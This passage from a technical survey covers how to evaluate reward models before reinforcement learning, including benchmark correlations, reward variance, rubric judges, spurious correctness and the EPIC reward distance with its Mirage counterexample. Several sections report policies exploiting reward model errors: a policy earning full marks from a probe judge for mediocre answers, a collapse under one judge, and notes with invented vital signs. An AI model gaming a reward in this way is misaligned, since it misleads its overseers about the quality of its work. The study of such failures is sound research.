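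Even these correlations may be higher than those in real projects. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many randomly chosen labels were wrong, so a less accurate model was probably worse on every kind of response. Reward models from different laboratories differ in their base model, data and biases, and a single score has to summarize all of these differences.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models that varied in these ways. The policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. The table groups their results by each reward model's starting model and preference data.

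| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with Tulu preference data or a mix | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with deliberately flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

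Eight of the nine reward models in the first row scored between about 56 and 69 on the benchmark, yet their policies finished within 1.2 points of one another. The ninth scored 49.8, but its policy reached 60.2, slightly above the group's average. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy under PPO.

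The correlation for PPO therefore depends on which reward models are included. Over all 17 it is about 0.7, but without the three that learned from flipped preferences it is about −0.7. Within the first row alone it is about −0.3, and the PPO results there are so close together that their order may be due to chance. The benchmark was useful for rejecting reward models that scored near the bottom, but not for choosing among those that scored above about 50.

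Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint found for each reward model across several training settings, which makes the PPO results look more alike than they might be in practice. If a policy peaked early and then deteriorated, the reported score would be its peak, so the comparison is little help in judging which reward models are safe to optimise for longer.

### The lineage effect

The poor PPO results of the Llama-based reward models are surprising because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both began as Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, including that later training. The gap remained when they reduced the KL penalty. The same reward models also scored misleadingly well on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the benchmark by Frick and colleagues.

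The cause is less clear. Preference data explains part of it, since the two reward models built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork data also did worse than the first group. The Tulu preference data includes responses written by Tulu 3 SFT, so training on it gives a reward model labelled examples of what the policy writes. Data can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the Tulu data alone and its policy still reached only 56.4.

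Malik and colleagues also had reward models rank responses by eight language models to 977 prompts. Each family of reward models ranked its own base model's writing higher than the other families did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward the Tulu policy for sounding like Llama, which would raise the learned reward without improving the answers. They did not test that explanation. They advise taking the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model and applying them to one's own base model.

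Frick and colleagues found more support for accuracy as a predictor. They used reward models to choose training pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses, and then ranked the trained policies by human votes on Chatbot Arena. Of the 12 metrics in their benchmark, plain pairwise accuracy on human preferences best predicted this ranking. Rank correlations had almost no predictive value.

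This is consistent with the finding that Wen and colleagues' metrics were interchangeable. Frick and colleagues' rank correlations compare the order of whole chatbots, which averages out most of the detail, while Wen and colleagues ranked responses to the same prompt. The human preferences in the test also came from the same website as the votes on the finished policies, so the test measured the preferences of the people who later judged those policies. DPO on a fixed set of pairs also gives a policy less opportunity than PPO does to exploit a reward model's errors, because the reward model never scores the policy's later outputs.

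### Reward variance

Accuracy leaves out how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the responses a particular policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(\hat R(x,y)-\hat R(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

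Suppose a policy writes four equally likely responses. One reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both models rank the responses in the same order, so their accuracy is identical, but the variance of the scores is 0.05 for the first and 0.000125 for the second, which is 400 times lower.

If the second model compressed all its scores equally, multiplying them by 20 would fix the problem. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model uses most of its range on responses the policy rarely writes. For example, it might give 0 to gibberish and about 0.9 to anything fluent. Its overall range is ordinary, so putting all reward models on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues do before comparing them, doesn't correct this.

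Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. Let $V$ be the average reward variance over the training prompts for the policy as it stands at the start. The time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$V^{-1/3}$$

and this applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. In the example above, the bound for the second reward model is about 7.4 times as long as for the first, since 7.4 is the cube root of 400.

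Razin and colleagues first prove that the gradient of the expected reward shrinks along with the reward variance when a policy uses the softmax function to turn internal scores into probabilities, as language models do. Training could still start slowly and then recover rapidly, so they also prove that the higher derivatives shrink, which keeps the gradient from growing quickly. The theorem covers ordinary language models that write one token at a time, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training uses noisy estimates from samples.

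Under these assumptions, low variance guarantees slow training. A learned reward with high variance may still fail to improve the true reward, and may rank few responses correctly. For the simplified policies mentioned earlier, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that orders almost every pair wrongly, yet training on it raises the true reward quickly. The model scores one good response far above all the others, and the policy learns to write that response.

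Their experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy and a larger public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They built a sixth by squeezing the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
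|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward never makes a ranking mistake, yet it raised the gold score far more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards beat training on the gold reward. But the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned rewards, and it could fall with longer training.

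After one pass, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in the gold score. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues designed one of them, the squeezed reward, to be accurate but useless. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five in the same order, so those five can't separate the two as predictors, and the evidence against on-policy accuracy comes from the squeezed reward.

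The same paper tests four public reward models with several policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the gold score did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, which a leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy cannot show.

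### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) found what looks like the same problem in a system that wasn't designed to show it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, each with its own list of marking criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. Most of the judges were probes, which are small linear classifiers that read the internal state of a frozen language model and output the probability that a response meets a criterion. GPT-4o supplied the labels for training and testing the probes, and also marked the finished policies.

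| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (macro-F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model that writes its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, and training with any of the judges raised that score. But the 8B probe, which was the most accurate judge on the fixed test set, produced the worst trained policy. The 8B model that wrote out yes-or-no verdicts was by far the least accurate, yet it produced the second-best policy.

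To find out why, Xie and colleagues examined groups of four responses to the same prompt late in training. The 8B probe gave every response in its sample a reward above 0.95. The average standard deviation of rewards within a group was 0.0005 for the 8B probe and 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. GRPO, the training algorithm, learns from reward differences within a group, and with the 8B probe there were almost none.

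The rewards may have been flat from the beginning, as in the theorem, or they may have become flat during training because the policy learned to get full marks for mediocre answers. Xie and colleagues took the sample at step 800, after the policy had trained against its judge for a long time. By then the 8B probe gave the policy an average reward of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave it 0.506. GPT-4o gave zero to one response that repeated stray formatting text many times. Measuring the spread of rewards at step 0 would help distinguish the two explanations.

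Common versions of GRPO divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which would magnify differences of 0.0005, and any noise in them, to normal size. The policy would then learn from noise rather than stall.

Spread alone doesn't explain the ranking either. The 8B model that wrote its verdicts had the widest spread, at 0.102, but trained a worse policy than the 1.7B probe. That fits Razin and colleagues' finding that variance and accuracy together predict better than variance alone. But the evidence is thin. The spread figures come from eight groups per judge, and the policy scores come from 100 prompts and one random seed. The 95% intervals for the 1.7B probe (0.573 to 0.708) and the 8B probe (0.432 to 0.575) barely overlap, and the 1.7B probe's interval overlaps widely with those for the 4B probe and the written verdicts.

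### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also choose the right response because of a feature that has nothing to do with quality. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write a comparison of two responses before choosing one. Two of these models were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks: Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. They then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's scores on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

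Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call spurious correctness. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the better response is sympathetic but also uses a bulleted list. A reward model that picks this response because of the bullets gets the label right, but training on that reward would teach the policy to add bullets. To measure spurious correctness, they had Gemini 3 Pro write or assemble a reference explanation for each label and check whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive point.

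On HelpSteer3, the first of the three benchmarks, RRM-32B's explanation was off in 59% of the cases where its choice was correct, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Counting only correct choices with a matching explanation gives a stricter score:

$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of spurious correct choices})$$

RRM-32B's fidelity score is 74.7% × 0.41, or about 31%. Across all the reward models used for training, the fidelity score correlated with the policy's average result at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. The correlation for ordinary accuracy was only 0.22 to 0.38.

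That contrast depends heavily on one of the seven reward models compared, RRM-32B, which is accurate but led to a collapse. Recalculating from the published scores without it gives correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score still has the higher correlations, but by a much smaller margin. Two of the remaining six models were trained with a method that directly rewards matching explanations, so they scored high on fidelity by design.

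One of the six is a counterexample. Training Qwen3-14B only to choose the right label lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy it trained did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1). A written explanation also may not reflect what determined the choice. Still, the pair that began the study is a good reason to read a sample of a reward model's explanations. Doing so takes little effort and might reveal a habit that a policy could exploit.

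### Whose responses to test on

Researchers disagree about whether a reward model must be tested on responses from the policy it will train (on-policy testing) or can be tested on responses from other sources (off-policy testing). The argument for on-policy testing is that the reward model scores only the policy's responses during training, so its accuracy on other responses may be irrelevant.

The experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. An off-policy benchmark would have scored the first model higher. They report that reward models that were strong off-policy but weak on-policy worked poorly for training policies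 and tended to cause reward hacking. The agreement between Xie and colleagues' 1.7B probe and GPT-4o also depended on which models had written the answers, falling from 0.835 to 0.741 on a larger test set that included responses from two other model families.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses. Under PPO, that accuracy had a correlation of 0.648 with the outcome, compared with 0.610 for accuracy on the original RewardBench responses, which came from many models. The difference is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.047. Under best-of-n, the correlation was clearly lower for the policy's own responses than for the original set (0.644 against 0.753).

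Differences between the reward models probably explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Random label flips make a reward model worse on all kinds of responses, so accuracy on almost any set of responses will put Wen and colleagues' ten models in roughly the right order. Razin and colleagues trained their models on different sources, which made each one more accurate on some kinds of responses than others, so the ranking depends on which responses are in the test set. Models on a public leaderboard are likely to resemble Razin and colleagues' models, because their makers used different data from one another.

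The test responses also differed in how closely they resembled the reward model's training data. Wen and colleagues compared their policy's responses with those of three other chat models of similar size, which may make similar mistakes. Pythia-2.8B is much weaker than many of the models that wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so a reward model trained on that dataset had few examples of the errors Pythia-2.8B makes.

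The stage of training could also matter. Razin and colleagues' correlations describe the improvement after one pass through the data, when the policy's responses are still similar to those it produced at the start. Wen and colleagues ran PPO with no KL penalty, which lets the policy move far from its starting point. By the end of such a run, responses from the original policy are off-policy too. Best-of-n moves the policy less, and comparisons between middling and poor responses were the best predictor in that setting.

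All this supports using the mixed test set recommended earlier. When the candidates have different base models, each comparison should use responses from one source, so that a bias towards its own family's style can't raise a reward model's score. The reward variance is worth computing at the same time. It requires only a few policy responses per prompt and their scores, with no labels, and it can be measured again on new responses during training.

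### How much the comparisons can show

The most recent study, *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, November 2026), found no clear relationship between held-out scores and the trained policy's success rate. The researchers adapted Robometer, the robot reward model discussed earlier, with four kinds of recorded failures: a person guiding the robot arm through a mistake, attempts by a robot policy, videos of human hands, and simulations. They scored the original model and the four adapted ones on 250 labelled attempts at five tasks, then used each model to train a real robot on three of those tasks. This gave 15 pairs of a held-out score and a success rate.

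The correlation with the trained policy's success was 0.40 for a score based on ranking attempts and 0.24 for one based on detecting success, but neither is statistically significant. The held-out scores did identify one reward that was bad by both measures, the unadapted Robometer on a cup-stacking task. It gave about half the maximum reward before the robot had moved a cup, and training with it cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. Among the other rewards, a better score did not reliably predict a better policy. On a pouring task, the reward model adapted with simulated failures made predictions close to the original's on an example attempt, but training with it led to 60% success, compared with 35% for the original.

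Several features of the design would weaken any relationship. All 250 test attempts came from two policies other than the one being trained. The training reward also included a human's judgement of whether each attempt had succeeded, which could make up for some of the reward model's mistakes. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used the same test set to decide how much failure data each adapted model should get, so the weakest versions were never tried on the robot. Each success rate came from only 20 trials, which gives a 60% rate a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Pooling three tasks of different difficulty also mixes differences between rewards with differences between tasks, as happens when easy and hard prompts are pooled.

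A non-significant result from 15 pairs is also compatible with a strong relationship. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 would run from −0.14 to 0.76. Lai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.37 for ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3, based on seven reward models, and the same calculation gives an interval from −0.53 to 0.88. Wen and colleagues' 90 pairings all come from the same ten reward models, so they are not 90 independent observations.

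Small samples are a particular concern when a group evaluates its own proposal, as often happens in this research. Malik and colleagues and Frick and colleagues each tested a benchmark they had built, and Lai and colleagues introduced the fidelity score and trained some of the reward models whose results supported it. This doesn't make their results wrong, and Malik and colleagues published the PPO results that count against their own benchmark. But with six or seven reward models and a dozen possible metrics, some metric is likely to correlate well by chance. To detect a true correlation of 0.4 four times out of five, a study needs about 47 independent reward models, each with its own training run. At 768 GPU-hours per run, as in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, that is about 36,000 GPU-hours.

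## Measuring the distance between two reward functions with EPIC

The held-out scores above are mostly for finished responses or attempts. A simulator returns the true reward for every step, so a team can compare the learned and true reward functions directly, without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to do this. It gives a distance between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the two rewards differ only in ways that can never change the optimal policy.

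### Changes that leave the optimal policy alone

Two rewards can differ at every step and still make the same behaviour optimal, so the simplest comparison, averaging their differences across steps, is misleading. For example, multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every policy's return by ten, so the best policy stays the same even though the average difference between the original and scaled rewards is large.

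Potential shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Engineers use shaping to give an agent hints. In a maze, a potential that rises towards the exit can reward the agent for getting closer long before it gets out. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel:

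$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

A state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains. Every policy that starts there loses the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, so their order doesn't change. An agent also can't gain by going in circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop may carry a positive shaping reward, but the discounted total is the same for every policy.

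Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward may change which policy is best.

For tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Otherwise an agent could prefer one ending to another just for its potential. When a language model answers a single question, the task ends with the response, so shaping only adds the same constant to the score of every response to that prompt, and GRPO subtracts that constant out.

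### The canonical form and the Pearson distance

EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of that reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from a distribution the evaluator chooses, and $A$ is an action drawn the same way. The terms are:

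- the original reward for the transition
- the average reward for leaving the new state $s'$, discounted by one step
- the average reward for leaving the old state $s$, subtracted
- the average reward over all states, discounted and subtracted, which is the same for every transition

Raising the potential of $s'$ by 1 raises the first term by $\gamma$ and lowers the second by the same amount. Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises the third by 1. The last term cancels the effect of these changes on the averages.

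EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_A),\,C(R_B)\big)}{2}}$$

EPIC computes the correlation over transitions drawn from the coverage distribution, which the evaluator also chooses. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the distance. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71, and a correlation of -1 gives 1. The square root spreads out values near zero, so even a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of about 0.07.

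In practice, both steps use samples. In their main experiments, Gleave and colleagues drew 32,768 transitions and averaged over 32,768 sampled pairs of an action and a next state for each one. That takes more than a billion reward queries, which is practical for a tiny network but not for a large language model. The averages also include transitions between states that may never follow one another, so EPIC queries a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) addresses this weakness.

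EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, which helps when a team can query the true reward only a limited number of times. The team can use those queries to fit a stand-in for the true reward and then compare every candidate with the stand-in. If the stand-in is 0.05 from the true reward and a candidate is 0.10 from the stand-in, the candidate is at most 0.15 from the true reward. The team still needs enough values of the true reward to establish that the stand-in is within 0.05 of it.

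### A worked example

An agent can move freely between two states, $x$ and $y$, or stay where it is. The discount factor is 0.5, and the coverage distribution gives all four transitions equal weight. Reward A gives 1 for every transition that ends in $y$, including staying there. A shaped copy of A uses a potential of 2 at $y$ and 0 at $x$. Reward B rewards only the move from $x$ to $y$.

| | $x \to x$ | $x \to y$ | $y \to x$ | $y \to y$ |
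|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped copy of A | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Reward B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Canonical form of A | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Canonical form of the shaped copy | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Canonical form of B | −0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

For example, the shaped copy's reward for moving from $x$ to $y$ is 2. The average reward for leaving $y$ is −1, which the discount halves to −0.5. The average for leaving $x$ is 1, and the average over all four transitions is 0. The canonical value is therefore 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5, the same as for reward A.

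Without the canonical form, the Pearson distance between A and its shaped copy is 0.38, while the distance between A and B is 0.46. With a larger potential of 10 at $y$, the shaped copy would be 0.49 from A, further than B, although it has the same optimal policy as A. The EPIC distance from A is 0 for the shaped copy with either potential and 0.53 for B.

The distance to B reflects a real difference in behaviour. Under A, the best policy goes to $y$ and stays there. Under B, staying gives no reward, so the best policy goes back and forth to collect the reward for each move from $x$ to $y$. Starting from $x$, the first policy has a return of 2 under reward A and the second has 1.33. If A is the true reward, training to the optimum on B therefore lowers the return by 0.67.

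### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If $R$ is the true reward, $\hat R$ is the learned one, and there are finitely many states and actions, then

$$G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

The norm $\|R\|_2$ is the square root of the average squared reward. The coverage constant $K$ is large enough that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite $K$ satisfies this condition, so there is no guarantee.

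The multiplier also comes from the steps of the proof. The proof rescales both canonical rewards to norm 1, after which the average gap between them over the coverage distribution is at most twice the EPIC distance. The optimal policies may visit the worst transitions up to $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution does, which adds a factor of $K$, and the error can recur at every step, which adds a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing two policies doubles the total, and converting back to the original units can multiply it by up to 4, so the constant is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16.

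Each step allows for the worst case, and the result is very loose. Suppose $K$ is 10, the reward's norm is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A distance of 0.036, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.997, then allows a regret of

$$16 \times 10 \times 1 \times 100 \times 0.036 = 576$$

However, if every reward lies between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200. The bound is below 200 only when the distance is below 0.0125, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9997. Even with $K$ at its minimum of 1, the distance would have to be below 0.125. In the two-state example, the bound is about 48, while the true regret is 0.67.

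The theorem's value is mostly qualitative. With adequate coverage, regret must go to zero as the distance does in any environment with the same states and actions. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. When every move succeeds, the same route is best under both rewards. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to keep away from squares with a penalty of 4. On the grid without slipping, watching the trained policies would reveal no difference between the rewards, but EPIC puts them 0.27 apart even when it uses only transitions from that grid.

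Regret can be low even when the distance is large. In an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, every policy earns the same return, so optimizing even a completely wrong reward produces zero regret.

### The PointMaze experiment

The experiment that best tests EPIC's predictions uses PointMaze, the walled maze mentioned earlier. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models on synthetic data from the true reward. One learned by regression on the true reward values, and another learned from preferences between short clips. The other two learned from an expert's demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning; one took only states as input, and the other took both states and actions.

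They measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. The mixture has a 5% chance of switching between the two policies at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
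|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances identify the two bad rewards under every coverage distribution. They were all computed in the original maze, but the prediction also holds in the changed one. This matters because policies trained in the original maze run straight into the moved wall, so watching them in the changed maze would reveal little about their rewards. The distance to the true reward also closely tracked regret during reward model training.

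EPIC was less useful for choosing between the two good rewards. The regression model was closer to the true reward by EPIC distance, but the preference model produced the better policy in the changed maze. That policy also scored higher than the one trained on the true reward, and the 95% intervals don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 against −7.14 to −5.82). No policy can score higher on the true reward than its optimal policy, so training on the true reward must have stopped short of the optimum. EPIC doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from, and neither does pairwise accuracy.

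The experiment is also small, with four learned rewards in one simple maze, and its labels contained no human error. The regression and preference models learned from the same kinds of transitions that Gleave and colleagues later used to measure distance, which favours them over the adversarial models.

### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. A policy trained on Mirage earned a return of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the changed one, about as bad as the worst adversarial model.

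Under random coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, less than half the regression model's. A team choosing by EPIC would have picked Mirage over all four learned rewards. This happened because the random policy rarely gets around the wall, so the samples contained very few transitions near the false goal. Expert coverage was even worse because the expert goes directly to the real goal and never passes the false one. The measured distance was 0.00005, the same as for the true reward compared with itself.

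Under mixed coverage, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397, about as bad as the state-only adversarial model's. The expert's stretches take the agent around the wall, and the random stretches let it wander away from the goal, sometimes to the false one.

Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately poor coverage distributions, and none of them exposed Mirage.

| Coverage distribution | Regression | Preferences | Mirage |
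|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| Expert | 0.034 | 0.100 | under 0.001 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| Random policy's states and actions, reshuffled | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.042 |
| Independent random numbers for every coordinate | 0.398 | 0.433 | under 0.001 |
| Random policy confined to a tiny square | 0.705 | 0.463 | under 0.001 |
| Policy that heads for the opposite corner | 0.206 | 0.349 | under 0.001 |

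Only one of the seven distributions gave a correct warning. Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. In the tiny square, the regression model's distance was 0.705, about the distance expected for an unrelated reward, even though policies trained with that model are nearly expert. The true reward probably varies so little there that small errors dominate the correlation.

The random-coverage result gave one hint of the false goal: its 95% interval ran from 0.003 to 0.035, a range wider than the estimate itself. The intervals for the four learned rewards were within 1% of their estimates. A wide interval suggests that a few rare transitions are driving the result. Expert coverage gave no such hint because the samples missed the false goal entirely.

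### Choosing the coverage distribution

Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Narrow coverage misses errors, while very broad coverage mostly samples impossible events, such as teleporting through a wall. A uniform distribution over every conceivable transition guarantees a finite $K$, but that $K$ is as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 405 for a three-by-three grid with five actions.

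The definition of $K$ also gives more specific guidance on which transitions to include, because it involves the best policy for the true reward and the best policy for the learned reward. An expert supplies transitions like those of the first policy. The second goes wherever the learned reward is too high, which in Mirage's case is where the first three measurements differed. The mixture reached that spot because the maze is small. In a larger environment, a team could briefly train a policy on the learned reward and add its transitions to the mixture. This gives up some of the computation EPIC saves, but it samples more of the errors that training would exploit.

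Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language-model judges in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They use a small number of trusted labels to correct a judge before training against it, and ask which responses to label. Their regret bound multiplies the corrected judge's remaining error by a coverage factor. Like $K$, this factor compares how often each response appears in the trained model's output and in the labelled sample. Their method, envelope sampling, first optimises the model against the uncorrected judge. It then samples responses from the optimised model, with extra weight on the rarer ones, and sends them for labelling.

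In one experiment, a model wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the judge overrated notes with invented vital signs. Before training, only 1.6% of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge using eight labelled notes and then trained the model against it. That share rose to 19.8% when the eight were ordinary notes and fell to 1.0% when they were envelope samples. Quality, as marked by GPT-5.6 Terra, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with the ordinary notes and rose slightly to 0.658 with the envelope samples, so the benefit was mainly in avoiding damage. No physicians marked the notes, and the results are averages over only three training seeds.

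A second experiment shows that ordinary sampling can waste many labels. The model answered 58 questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and it agreed with the user only 3.1% of the time. To collect both answers to every question, Dandapanthula and colleagues needed more than 14,000 draws from the original model but about 450 from the envelope.

Narrow coverage may also explain a disappointing result for EPIC. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code. It measured how far these rewards were from each benchmark's reference reward, using 1,024 transitions per task from a competent policy. The average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 on ten Meta-World tasks, which use a robot arm, and 0.3 to 0.45 on four Gym MuJoCo tasks, which involve simulated running,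 hopping, swimming and reaching. Random rewards scored 0.65 on Meta-World and 0.74 on MuJoCo.

The rewards were clearly better than random, but their distances barely predicted how well the policies did. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the Meta-World tasks and 0.08 on the Gym MuJoCo tasks, where a useful distance would give a strongly negative number. This may be because the distances were measured only on states that a successful policy visits, as with the expert coverage in PointMaze, and could have missed errors elsewhere. The study did not test this explanation by trying other coverage distributions. The distances were also too large for the regret bound to help under the assumptions used earlier. The PointMaze results had already shown that EPIC separates good rewards from bad ones more reliably than it ranks similar ones.

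Coverage also has to include the tasks where a team will use the reward. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated reward models on step-by-step progress in five text environments. The rewards depend only on the state, so the canonical form reduces to the reward of the new state times a constant, plus another constant, and EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two sets of rewards. A model trained only on an online shopping task was 0.24 from the true reward on that task, but 0.62 to 0.71 from it in the other four environments. In three of those, it was no better than an unrelated reward.

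It is sensible to compute EPIC separately on transitions from a random policy, a competent policy, a mixture of the two, and a policy trained briefly on the learned reward. In PointMaze, the distances for the four learned rewards changed by less than a factor of two across the first three distributions, while Mirage's distance rose more than twentyfold from the random policy to the mixture. If one distribution gives a much larger distance than the others, the transitions that cause it are the first to inspect.

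## Later distance measures: DARD, STARC and methods that need no true reward

Most later measures fix a particular fault in EPIC. DARD and SRRD deal with transitions that can't happen or that nobody recorded, and STARC ignores differences in reward that no policy can affect. The trajectory alignment coefficient and PPAC compare the learned reward with ranked behaviour instead of the true reward.

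### DARD and impossible transitions

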